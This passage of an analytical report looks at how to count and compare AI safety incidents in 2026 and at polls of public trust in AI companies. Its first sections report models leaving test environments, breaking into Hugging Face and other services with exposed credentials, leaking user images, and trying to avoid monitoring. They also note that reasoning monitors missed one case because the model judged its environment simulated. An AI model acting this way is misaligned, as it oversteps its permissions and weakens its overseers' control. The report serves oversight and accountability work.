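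OpenAI's total rose in much the same way. The day before it announced the Hugging Face case, it described another model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. On July 28 it reported that its models had used exposed passwords or similar credentials to enter a few accounts on other services. More cases came out in September, including one in which OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and a breach of an Australian government website.

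However, better detection does not explain the Hugging Face case, because the victim found that intrusion. OpenAI's candor was needed only to link the intrusion to the company. A break-in that the victim discovers is therefore stronger evidence against a company than one the company finds in its own files, even if both did equal damage.

This does not imply that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI is hiding similar break-ins, but a clean record is weak evidence of safety unless the company can show that it searched thoroughly. Anthropic urged other AI developers to carry out reviews like its own. Outsiders would learn far more from a published review that found nothing than from no published review.

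### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026 the known cases began to look like a small fraction of the total. Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included both failed and successful attempts, and most had caused no known real-world harm. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave.

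Mills pointed out that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small rate of misbehavior can produce a very large count. In one example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an adversarial experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, the same model would make about 15 attempts in 1,000 runs and about 1,500 in 100,000. Even 10,000 attempts would require about 667,000 such runs. The reported total must therefore come from an enormous number of tests or, more likely, include many other kinds of misbehavior. Mills's sources also mentioned attempts to bypass safeguards and avoid monitoring.

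The type of test matters even more than the number of tests. All the rates below are for Anthropic's models.

| Setting | What counts as an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests that Anthropic reviewed in July | Breaking into a real organization | 6 in 141,006 runs (0.004%) |
| Adversarial tests of Opus 5.5 | Trying to leave the test environment | 1.5% |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Any unauthorized action on the internet | 21% |
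| Simulation based on the Mythos 5 break-in, newer models | A severely harmful action | About 30% |
| The same simulation, Mythos 5 | A severely harmful action | About 80% |

Anthropic built the simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did and whether its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, would do the same. Running it 1,000 times with Mythos 5 for safety research would add about 800 severely harmful actions, all simulated, to a simple count, whereas a company that ignored the original break-in would add none.

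No breakdown by company is available for the tens of thousands of cases, so they cannot be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic. They do suggest that the ten incidents in the table of main incidents are a selection, shaped by which events caused visible harm and which ones someone chose to publish.

### What a fair comparison would need

Companies would have to agree on what to count. A useful record would separate attempts from successes and ordinary use from testing, grade severity on one scale, and describe the part each company played in an event. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows why the circumstances matter. Its models reached the internet by mistake in the tests run with its partner, while AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

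Each company would also have to publish how much opportunity there was for incidents. For break-ins, that means the number of test runs, how many had internet access and which safeguards were off. For harm to users, it means the number of conversations, ideally with separate figures for minors and for people who mention self-harm.

The detection rate is harder to obtain, but two separate searches of the same records can give a rough estimate. If one search finds *a* incidents, another finds *b*, and *m* incidents turn up in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its later scan found four, including those three. The estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3, or 4, which would mean that the July search found three-quarters of the incidents and the later scan found all of them. These rates are probably too high, because the formula assumes that the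 searches were independent. The same company ran both with its own models, and both could miss incidents that are hard to recognize.

Another method is to run a company's monitoring systems on known incidents and count how many they catch. When Anthropic tried this, its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior from its break-ins, but monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. If every company ran the same check on the same incidents, outsiders could begin to compare detection rates.

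Companies would have less control over the results if an outsider counted the incidents. METR is involved in all three of the summer's big cases. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it broad access to records and staff for at least eight weeks. It worked with Redwood Research on OpenAI's case, and AISI said it intended to have METR review its incident. Using one evaluator makes the findings easier to compare, but any weakness in METR's methods would affect all of them.

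A law could require companies to report incidents, but the reports' usefulness would depend on the law's details. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026. The bill would require reports of certain grave events only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail). As written, that exemption would seem to cover every break-in in the table, even though the sponsors cited the Hugging Face case in support of the bill.

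Rare events would be hard to compare even with complete data. Suppose two companies each run 141,006 tests, and one has the incident rate implied by Anthropic's three July incidents while the other has twice that rate. The company with the higher rate would have six incidents on average, but about a 15% chance of three or fewer. The other would have about an 8% chance of six or more. To rank companies confidently, researchers would need far more tests or a count of smaller, more frequent failures. AISI's challenge could supply such a count if it were run many more times on every company's models with the internet connection closed.

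## Surveys of public trust in AI companies

People can reward a company for careful safety work, or punish it for an incident, only if they know which company it is. Most Americans have heard of Google and OpenAI, but about three in four have no opinion of Anthropic, which experts grade highest. Americans with opinions rank the companies somewhat as the experts do. But their answers also vary with how popular the products are, who owns the companies and which party the respondents support, so the similarity does not show that the public knows much about safety.

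### Most people have no view of most AI companies

Morning Consult, a polling company, asks US adults every day whether they trust various brands. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for March and April 2026. The share of adults with no opinion was 80% for xAI, 73% for Anthropic, 47% for Google's Gemini, 44% for OpenAI and 32% for Meta AI. Adults who do not use AI were about 20 percentage points more likely to have no opinion of any given brand.

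Some of these people had never heard of the company. In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters which companies they had heard of (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*). Two other surveys covered products: Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), with 1,690 respondents, and one of 1,177 people interviewed in September 2025, reported in Caliber's *Few People Trust AI — and the Fence Sitters May Decide Its Future*.

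| Company and product | Heard of the product, September 2025 (Caliber) | Heard of the company, March 2026 (Alvarez and colleagues) | Heard of the product, June 2026 (Verasight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | 67% | 96% | 83% |
| Meta, Meta AI | Not given | At least 92% | 67% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 83% | 74% | 90% |
| Anthropic, Claude | 21% | 47% | 51% |
| xAI, Grok | 26% | 15% | 51% |

Only 1.8% of the voters said they had heard of Moros, a company that Alvarez and colleagues invented as a check, so few people seem to have been guessing. Claude became much better known between the two product surveys, although differences in method may explain some of the rise.

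Survey answers depend heavily on the name used in the question. In one survey, 15% of voters had heard of xAI, but 51% of adults had heard of its chatbot when Verasight listed it as "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)". Many people who say they have no opinion of xAI may well have one of Grok or Musk.

### What the polls find about each company

Morning Consult asks people whether they trust each brand "to do the right thing", a broader question than safety. A person might distrust Meta because of its privacy record without having a view on how it tests its models. No poll described here asks people to rate each company's safety, so general trust has to serve as a proxy.

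Net trust is the percentage of people who trust a company minus the percentage who distrust it. The last column below leaves out everyone without an opinion.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Change from April 2025 to April 2026 | Net trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +6.0 | +43 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | -2.2 | +16 |
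| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | -5.0 | +12 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +1.4 | +31 |
| xAI | About 9% | 11% | 80% | About -2 | -5.5 | About -10 |

(One of the figures for xAI is missing from Morning Consult's chart, but it must be about 3% for the answers to add up to 100%.)

Some of the yearly changes may be noise. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. Even with 5,000, chance could easily move net trust by about 2 points for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI, so public opinion of either company may not have changed. xAI's fall would be distinguishable from chance even with 700 people a month, Gemini's rise with about 1,000, and Meta AI's fall with about 2,000. The flood of sexualized images from Grok came during that year, but comparing one April with the next cannot show that any single event caused xAI's fall.

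Four of the five brands have positive net trust, even though Americans say they dislike AI companies. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that 23% of people in competitive congressional districts viewed AI companies favorably and 65% unfavorably. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other pollsters also find negative views. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys about AI and found more negative than positive views in every one, although the size of the gap depended on the wording. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain are not fans of the big AI companies.

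People asked about "AI companies" probably think of the technology's effects on society, while those asked about a brand think of a product they use or a company they already know. Trust differs even between a company and its product. Laughlin reports net trust of +18 for ChatGPT in the United States, twice the figure for OpenAI.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, the best-known ranking of corporate reputations, places Anthropic much higher than Morning Consult does. The poll ranks the companies most on Americans' minds, and Axios reported in May 2026 that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Giles (2026), in *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?*, adds that Google's parent, Alphabet, got a "very good" score, while people felt less favorably about Meta and X Corp, which runs Musk's social network.

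This ranking does not measure safety either; Chewy, a pet supply company, came first. The 53-place gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may also reflect only a small difference in scores. OpenAI was 68th in 2024 too, with a score of 71.8, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024). Nvidia came first that year with 81.2, so fewer than 10 points separated first place from 68th. Anthropic has no earlier score because it was new to the poll in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

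### Why it matters whom a pollster asks

Anthropic could rank 15th for reputation in the Harris Poll even though about half of Americans have not heard of it, because the poll asks only people who know a company to rate it. Axios (2026) describes the method. In December 2025, 6,226 Americans named the companies they thought had the best and worst reputations, and Harris selected the 100 named most often. Between February 13 and March 3, 2026, a second group of 18,523 people rated companies they said they were very or somewhat familiar with. About 325 of them rated each company.

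Morning Consult's figures show how much this choice matters. Among adults with an opinion of the company, net trust is 31 for Anthropic and 12 for Meta AI. Multiplying by the share of adults who have an opinion, about 26% for Anthropic and 68% for Meta AI, gives both companies a net trust of about 8 among all adults. Anthropic has fewer admirers and fewer critics than Meta AI. Harris's method removes the disadvantage of being little known.

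It also introduces a bias, because people who have heard of Anthropic differ from the general public. Alvarez and colleagues found that voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 points more likely to have heard of it than those with a high school education or less, and men were about 12 points more likely than women. Laughlin reports that college graduates and men also trust AI brands generally more than other people do, so Anthropic's good rating may partly reflect who rates it. Harris weights its raters to resemble the adult population, but weighting cannot show how people who have never heard of the company would rate it.

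Little-known companies also did well in Caliber's survey. Cohere, a developer that sells mainly to businesses, scored 81 out of 100 for trust and liking among the few people who knew it. This was the highest score of any company, and Meta's was the lowest, at 61. Yet Cohere came last when SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Its trust score presumably comes from customers and developers who like its products, and a sample of 1,177 cannot have included many of them.

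If everyone without an opinion of Anthropic came to judge it as the minority with an opinion do, its net trust would rise from +8 to about +31. It would stay at +8 if they split evenly. The polls do not show which is more likely.

### Public trust compared with expert grades

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index ranked these five companies in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The table compares that order with Morning Consult's results, using Gemini's result for Google. It ranks Meta AI and Anthropic 3.5 each where they tie for third place.

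| Company | Expert rank | Public rank, all adults | Squared difference | Public rank, people with an opinion | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 3.5 | 6.25 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 10.5 | | 6 |

Among people with an opinion, the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.7. Among all adults, it is 0.475 by the same formula and 0.46 after correcting for ties.

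Neither figure is strong evidence. With only five companies, chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. The lower figure also depends on how Meta AI and Anthropic are ranked. Morning Consult's chart lists the brands by net trust and places Meta AI just above Anthropic, presumably because of decimals that the chart omits. Ranking Meta third and Anthropic fourth would lower the correlation from 0.46 to 0.3.

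The correlations also depend on the edition of the index. When Morning Consult did its polling, the latest edition was from December 2025, in which xAI was ahead of Meta. With those grades, the correlations are only 0.31 among all adults and 0.6 among people with an opinion.

Among people with an opinion, nearly all of the disagreement with the experts comes from Google, which they trust most and the experts rank third. The other four companies are in exactly the experts' July order. That would happen by chance one time in 24, but it is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because Google is the company whose removal most improves the match.

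The public's ranking of AI companies could match the experts' grades perfectly even if people had not used the experts' evidence. The public and the graders could both dislike xAI because of the Grok images, or the public could dislike it because of Musk. The public could also disagree with the experts without being wrong. The index gives much more attention to extreme risks than to jobs, so a well-informed person with ordinary concerns might rank the companies differently. Laughlin asked 1,048 adults which statements about AI companies they agreed with. The most common complaints were that people had used the companies' products to spread misinformation (39%) and that the products threatened jobs (38%). Only 20% saw a real risk that AI would end human civilization.

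### What people's answers rest on

Few pollsters ask people why they trust a company. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the consulting firm Slingshot Strategies, came closest by collecting open-ended spoken answers from 1,087 adults between March 23 and April 3. One question named six companies, along with most of their chatbots, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most people had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart.

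Those who did have views talked about ethical conduct, privacy, surveillance, and whether companies put profit before the public good. Several praised Anthropic for limiting military and surveillance uses of its models, the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon. xAI and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the military, drew the most negative comments. These judgments were mostly about conduct that had been in the news. No one in Slingshot's summary brought up a safety test, an audit or a grade.

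Later questions described particular events, so the answers show how people react to an event more than whether it had already shaped their opinion. After hearing a description of the Grok images, 34% expressed outrage or disgust, and 13% said they had not heard about the incident. The true share was probably higher than 13%, because respondents did not have to say whether they had heard about it.

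#### Use and parent companies

People may simply trust what they use. Verasight found that among people who had heard of at least one AI tool, 46% had used Gemini in the past 30 days, 45% ChatGPT, 11% Meta AI, 9% Claude and 8% Grok. The rank correlation with net trust among all adults is about 0.97 for usage, compared with 0.46 for the expert grades.

This is partly arithmetic, since a company that few people know cannot have high net trust among everyone surveyed. Among people with an opinion, trust has a correlation of 0.7 with both use and the expert grades, and five companies are too few to separate the two explanations. The gaps between Meta AI, Claude and Grok are within the survey's margin of error. People may also use a product because they already trust it.

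Changes in use and trust over time are evidence against the idea that use alone creates trust. According to Laughlin, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands rose at first but fell from about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026, while use kept growing.

A familiar parent company also seems to increase trust. Microsoft's Copilot has net trust of +21, slightly above ChatGPT's +18, although fewer than half as many people use it. Gemini probably benefits from Google's name. In another survey, of 302 adults, Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* found that Gemini and ChatGPT, both widely known, were the two brands clearly above average on both reputation and emotional connection.

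Meta's name has the opposite effect. Meta AI is the only brand that most people who do not use AI have an opinion about, which Laughlin attributes to the prominence of Facebook and Meta. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reported that people trusted Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI more than companies known mainly for social media, such as Meta and X. If Meta's reputation depends on its social media business, the company could greatly improve its model testing and see little change in how the public views it. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index too late for the spring polls to test this.

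#### Party

In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score in the Harris Poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, Axios reported. The Harris Poll links the wider split over AI companies to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and to the Trump administration's support for AI.

Any change in OpenAI's safety practice since 2024 was the same for supporters of both parties, so it cannot by itself explain why their trust in the company diverged. They must be hearing about different things or judging the same things differently.

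The gap for Anthropic is only 1 point. Its reputation may not depend on party, or partisan effects may cancel out. Democrats may like a company that clashed with the administration, while Republicans are warmer toward AI companies in general. The Harris raters answered while the Pentagon dispute was in the news. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, according to Alvarez and colleagues, so the Republicans who rated it may be less typical of their party.

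#### Executives

Opinions of executives can differ sharply from opinions of their companies. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 71% did not trust Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, 70% Musk and 69% OpenAI's Sam Altman. *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) puts the figure for Dario Amodei at about 75%.

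So the head of the company with the best safety grade did worse than the head of the one with the lowest grade of these five. Amodei's result may partly reflect obscurity. The only answers reported in these accounts are "trust" and "don't trust", and if there was no third option, a person who had never heard of him would probably have chosen "don't trust". Young adults are also a skeptical group; Laughlin found that Generation Z trusts AI brands less than any older generation does.

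The link between opinions of an executive and opinions of the company is clearest for xAI. Slingshot Strategies found that people's views of Grok depended less on the chatbot than on how they already felt about Musk. In July 2025, six months before the Grok images spread, Navigator Research found that 31% of respondents viewed Musk favorably and 56% unfavorably. Some of the distrust of xAI therefore probably predates its best-known safety failure.

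### What pollsters ask about audits and scorecards

None of these pollsters reports asking whether people had heard of a safety scorecard or an external audit, or whether a good result would make them trust a company more. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, lists every AI question in the center's surveys of early and mid-2026. The questions cover regulation, data centers, jobs and many other effects of AI, but none names a company or mentions an audit or a grade. This omission is unfortunate because Annenberg recruits its panel by random sampling, so its sample is probably better than most of the others.

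Verasight did ask about audits, but as a matter of policy. In its survey, 89% of people supported requiring AI companies to publish safety test results, and the same share supported requiring independent review before release. These figures may exaggerate how much thought people have given to the subject, since the reported answers include no "not sure". Another question, which did allow for uncertainty, asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. In response, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

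People can also want audits without relying on them. When Caliber asked people whether a company's openness about how it uses AI would make them trust it more, 25% agreed, 31% disagreed and 39% were neutral. The question was about companies that use AI, not specifically those that build it, and about openness rather than independent checks. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that publishing more documents would increase public trust.

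YouGov surveyed 51,993 people for Anthropic in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. When asked to choose up to three ways to make AI benefit humanity, 47% chose legal liability for harm and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power.

Anthropic is an interested party. It chose the questions and which results to highlight, and its announcement promotes its own proposal for mandatory independent testing. A finding that people distrust AI companies in general is unflattering to Anthropic but supports that proposal. The very large sample reduces random error but does not remove any bias in the questions. The published results do not compare AI companies with one another, so they cannot show whether people trust Anthropic more than its rivals.

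Pollsters ask more readily about events and dangers than about audits. Slingshot described the Grok images and the Pentagon dispute to its respondents. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked about AI companies' ability to control their models and to stop people from using them to hack confidential data. Because surveys include so many questions about incidents and so few about audits, researchers are more likely to find that incidents matter.

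An experiment could correct this. Verasight told a random half of its respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill and the other half only that "a Senator" had. A pollster could likewise show some people a company's safety grade, others an account of an incident, and others nothing, then ask them all how much they trust the company.

### Does public trust follow either practice or incidents?

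For most people and most companies, safety reputation probably follows neither measured practice nor well-known incidents. People with no opinion of Anthropic have not been impressed by its safety grade or alarmed by its incidents. Opinions of Google and Meta are common, but many people formed theirs before either company released a chatbot.

Differences between countries also suggest that trust depends heavily on something other than a company's conduct. Laughlin reports that ChatGPT's net trust is +80 in Nigeria, +73 in India, +18 in the United States and +3 in Canada. OpenAI's tests and safeguards cannot differ enough between these countries to explain a 77-point gap. Local news, local use and general attitudes to technology are more likely causes. Within the United States, net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly also varies with income, from +11 among people earning over $100,000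 a year to -22 among those earning under $50,000.

Among people with an opinion, companies with more cases in the Future of Life Institute's record of incidents were more trusted, with a rank correlation of about 0.87. This may be because popular products attract both trust and lawsuits. Also, most of Google's cases are about Character.AI, and few people would connect those with Gemini.

The public clearly gives the Grok images more weight than other cases, which a simple count does not capture. Slingshot found that the reaction to them was more viscerally negative than to anything else it asked about, and that it crossed the usual political and social divisions. xAI also had the largest fall in net trust and is the only one of the five companies that more people distrust than trust. Anthropic's refusal, another single, widely reported event, drew praise. Memorable events therefore probably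 influence the minority who can tell AI companies apart, although these events cannot explain most of the differences in trust. There is no comparable evidence that audits or test results have reached the public.

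## How opinion moved after well-known events in 2026

Only one well-known event in 2026 visibly moved people from one AI company toward another. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in late February and OpenAI signed a contract instead, US downloads of Claude roughly doubled in two days. Poll results changed much less after companies disclosed, from July onward, that their AI agents had broken into outside systems. There was no clear change in trust or app use when the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index came out.

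Researchers can treat each of these events as a natural experiment, a change they did not arrange, and compare opinion before and after it. The comparison is convincing only if nothing else important happened at the same time, or if researchers can use a similar company that the event did not affect to estimate what would have happened anyway. None of the three cases fully meets that standard.

### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract

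Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On Friday, February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his company's own deal with the Pentagon. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said the deal included Anthropic's core limits. People who switched apps that weekend were therefore not choosing between two contracts that clearly differed on safety.

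The most detailed figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app usage. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports these day-over-day changes in the United States.

| | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not given |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | -13% | -5% |
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Not given | +295% | Not given |
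| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Not given | +775% | +100% |

Claude's downloads rose 37% and then 51%, so they about doubled between Thursday and Saturday (1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07). ChatGPT's three changes multiply to about 0.94, so its Sunday downloads were only about 6% below Thursday's.

Uninstalls of ChatGPT roughly quadrupled, though Lee does not say how many there were. Its daily US app users were only 2% below the previous week's level, and visits to its website were down 17%. Both comparisons appear to be between a Sunday and an earlier Monday, when more people are at work, so they may overstate the loss.

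Google had no part in the dispute, so its Gemini app offers a comparison, though a rough one because some people who left ChatGPT may have moved to it. Gemini's US downloads grew 9% a day over the same period, compared with a usual 2%. A general rise in interest in chatbots therefore cannot explain most of Claude's surge.

Other firms' estimates also show a surge in Claude downloads but differ on its size. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports that Appfigures, another tracking firm, estimated Claude's growth on Saturday at 88% and found that it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads that day. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude passed ChatGPT on Monday, March 2. Similarweb's estimates, published in Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off*, still put ChatGPT ahead on Sunday, with 312,210 downloads to Claude's 185,510, which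 is fewer than one Claude download per thousand American adults.

### What else was lifting Claude

Claude had been climbing the app rankings for weeks. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th among free iPhone apps in the United States on January 28, and it rose sharply in February after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly data brief, attributes Claude's success mainly to better products and campaigns to get people to install the app, and less to public support for Anthropic. Better products and install campaigns fit the steady climb through February, but they don't explain well why downloads doubled in the two days after the refusal.

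ChatGPT was also losing market share before the Pentagon deal. Its share of daily US users among the seven largest chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) used a different measure from the same firm and reported a fall from 69.1% to 45.3% over the year to January. Someone who compared only February with March would therefore blame the deal for a decline that had begun at least six months earlier.

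The United States and Israel also began bombing Iran that weekend, hours after Hegseth's declaration and with the help of Anthropic's own tools, as Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The war may have made people more uneasy about any company that worked with the military. If many of them had known that the military was already using Claude, Anthropic might have gained less.

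### How long the change lasted

Claude topped the download chart only briefly. ChatGPT had regained first place by March 9, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026), a podcast summary that attributed the surge to the news cycle. But Claude's share of daily US users among the seven largest chatbot apps rose from nearly 4% in February to 10% in March, according to Apptopia's April brief, and the June brief put it at roughly 17%. In April, Claude was among the ten most downloaded apps in the world, according to Appfigures data in Ariel's *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April* (2026).

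Surveys suggest a more modest shift. The research organization Epoch AI (2026) and the polling company Ipsos asked random samples of US adults which AI services they had used in the past week.

| Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Used Claude in the past week | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3–5 | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4% to 3.6% |
| March 13–15 | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7% to 5.2% |
| April 3–5 | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4% to 5.4% |

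These figures suggest that use rose in early March and then held steady for at least three weeks. They do not show how much the dispute contributed, because the earliest survey came several days after it. Pew Research Center surveyed adults just before the dispute, from February 17 to 23, and 6% said they used Claude (*ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026). But Pew asked whether people ever used it, so the 6% cannot be used as a baseline for Epoch AI's weekly figures. Epoch AI also warns that the upward trend is barely statistically significant, would not be significant after correcting for testing ten services at once, and cannot be attributed to any particular event.

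The share of people who preferred Claude barely rose. YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) asked people who use generative AI which tool they preferred. Between February and July, Claude's share rose 0.8 percentage points, Gemini's rose 6.8 and ChatGPT's fell 5.9. Gemini no longer works as a comparison over a period that long, because Google had plenty of news of its own. Subtracting Gemini's gain from Claude's would imply that the dispute lowered Claude's share by 6 points, which is hard to believe. In YouGov's *How does ChatGPT compare to other AI brands among Americans*, ChatGPT was still better liked among people who had heard of each brand, scoring 22.4 to Claude's 15.2.

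General trust hardly moved either. In the Morning Consult tracking that Laughlin reported, Anthropic's net trust rose 3.6 points relative to OpenAI's in the year to April 2026, a change that chance could easily produce.

### Whose side people took

Pollsters mostly asked about the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth after it had become a public fight. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12. After reading a description of the dispute, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth, and 21% were not sure.

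| Voters | Side with Anthropic | Side with Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |

A split this wide suggests that many voters were judging the Trump administration as much as Anthropic. Some Trump voters also argued, for reasons unrelated to safety, that a company that takes government money should not tell the government how to use what it bought.

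The dispute probably drew on opinions that people already had. The technology think tank ITIF published *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) on February 26, the day before Hegseth's declaration. It found that 67% of adults thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even when the government disagrees. In March, the advocacy group ARI (2026) found that 66% wanted the military to adopt safeguards against AI surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The two questions are too different to show a change in opinion, and ARI has an interest in a result that favors safeguards.

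Online discussion provides better before-and-after evidence. Digiday reports scores from Pulsar, a firm that tracks online conversation, measuring how positively people discussed each company. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's fall accounted for about 70% of the increase in the gap between them. According to Bulldog Reporter, a public relations publication, 24% of press coverage of OpenAI in the dispute was negative, double the share for Anthropic. Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

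Specialists were less united. *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said the dispute had helped Anthropic's reputation as a safety-minded developer. It also quoted Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University. She held Anthropic half responsible for the problem because, in her view, its exaggerated claims had helped persuade the military to use unreliable technology.

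### Why downloads are weak evidence about safety

People had many reasons to download Claude that weekend. Some disliked the war or the president. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that people explained their switch by citing OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a group supporting Trump. Others may have been curious about an app in the headlines, and once Claude topped the chart, its ranking brought it more publicity.

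In January, 58.3% of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT, and that share had grown by May. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT, even though Claude's daily US users had increased about twelvefold since the start of the year.

Grok is the clearest example of why app use shouldn't be treated as a measure of trust. Grok's share of daily US app users grew from 8% in September 2025 to over 15% in February 2026, despite the scandal over its sexualized images and a large fall in net trust in xAI. Some people may have installed it because it had fewer limits.

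### The pledge Anthropic weakened that week

Anthropic's new safety policy took effect on February 24, three days before Hegseth's declaration. It dropped the company's earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. This was more relevant to Anthropic's safety practice than the Pentagon dispute was, because it changed what the company might do with its own dangerous model.

TIME and PC Gamer covered the change, but Claude's downloads still doubled within days, so any harm the news did to Anthropic's standing with app users was small compared with the gain from the dispute. According to Digiday, the public was responding to "the fight it can see" and missed the details of the policy. That is plausible, but people may also have known about both the change and the dispute and cared more about surveillance and weapons.

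Change Research asked voters about Anthropic's limits on military use but not about its pause pledge, so its results can't show how each affected trust in the company. A pollster could have tested this that March by asking a sample of adults whether they had heard of each event, and then how much they trusted Anthropic to prevent harm. Trust would probably be lower among people who had heard only about the pledge.

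### Polls after the summer's break-ins

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported break-ins by its models on July 30, and more cases became public through September. If people judge companies by memorable incidents, these were likely to change their minds. Four pollsters repeated a question in 2026 that might show an effect.

| Pollster and question | Earlier result | Later result |
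|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | About the same (March 30) | 53% (September 30) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
| Navigator Research: favorable minus unfavorable views of AI | -9 (September) | +1 (October 1–5) |
| Gallup: trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

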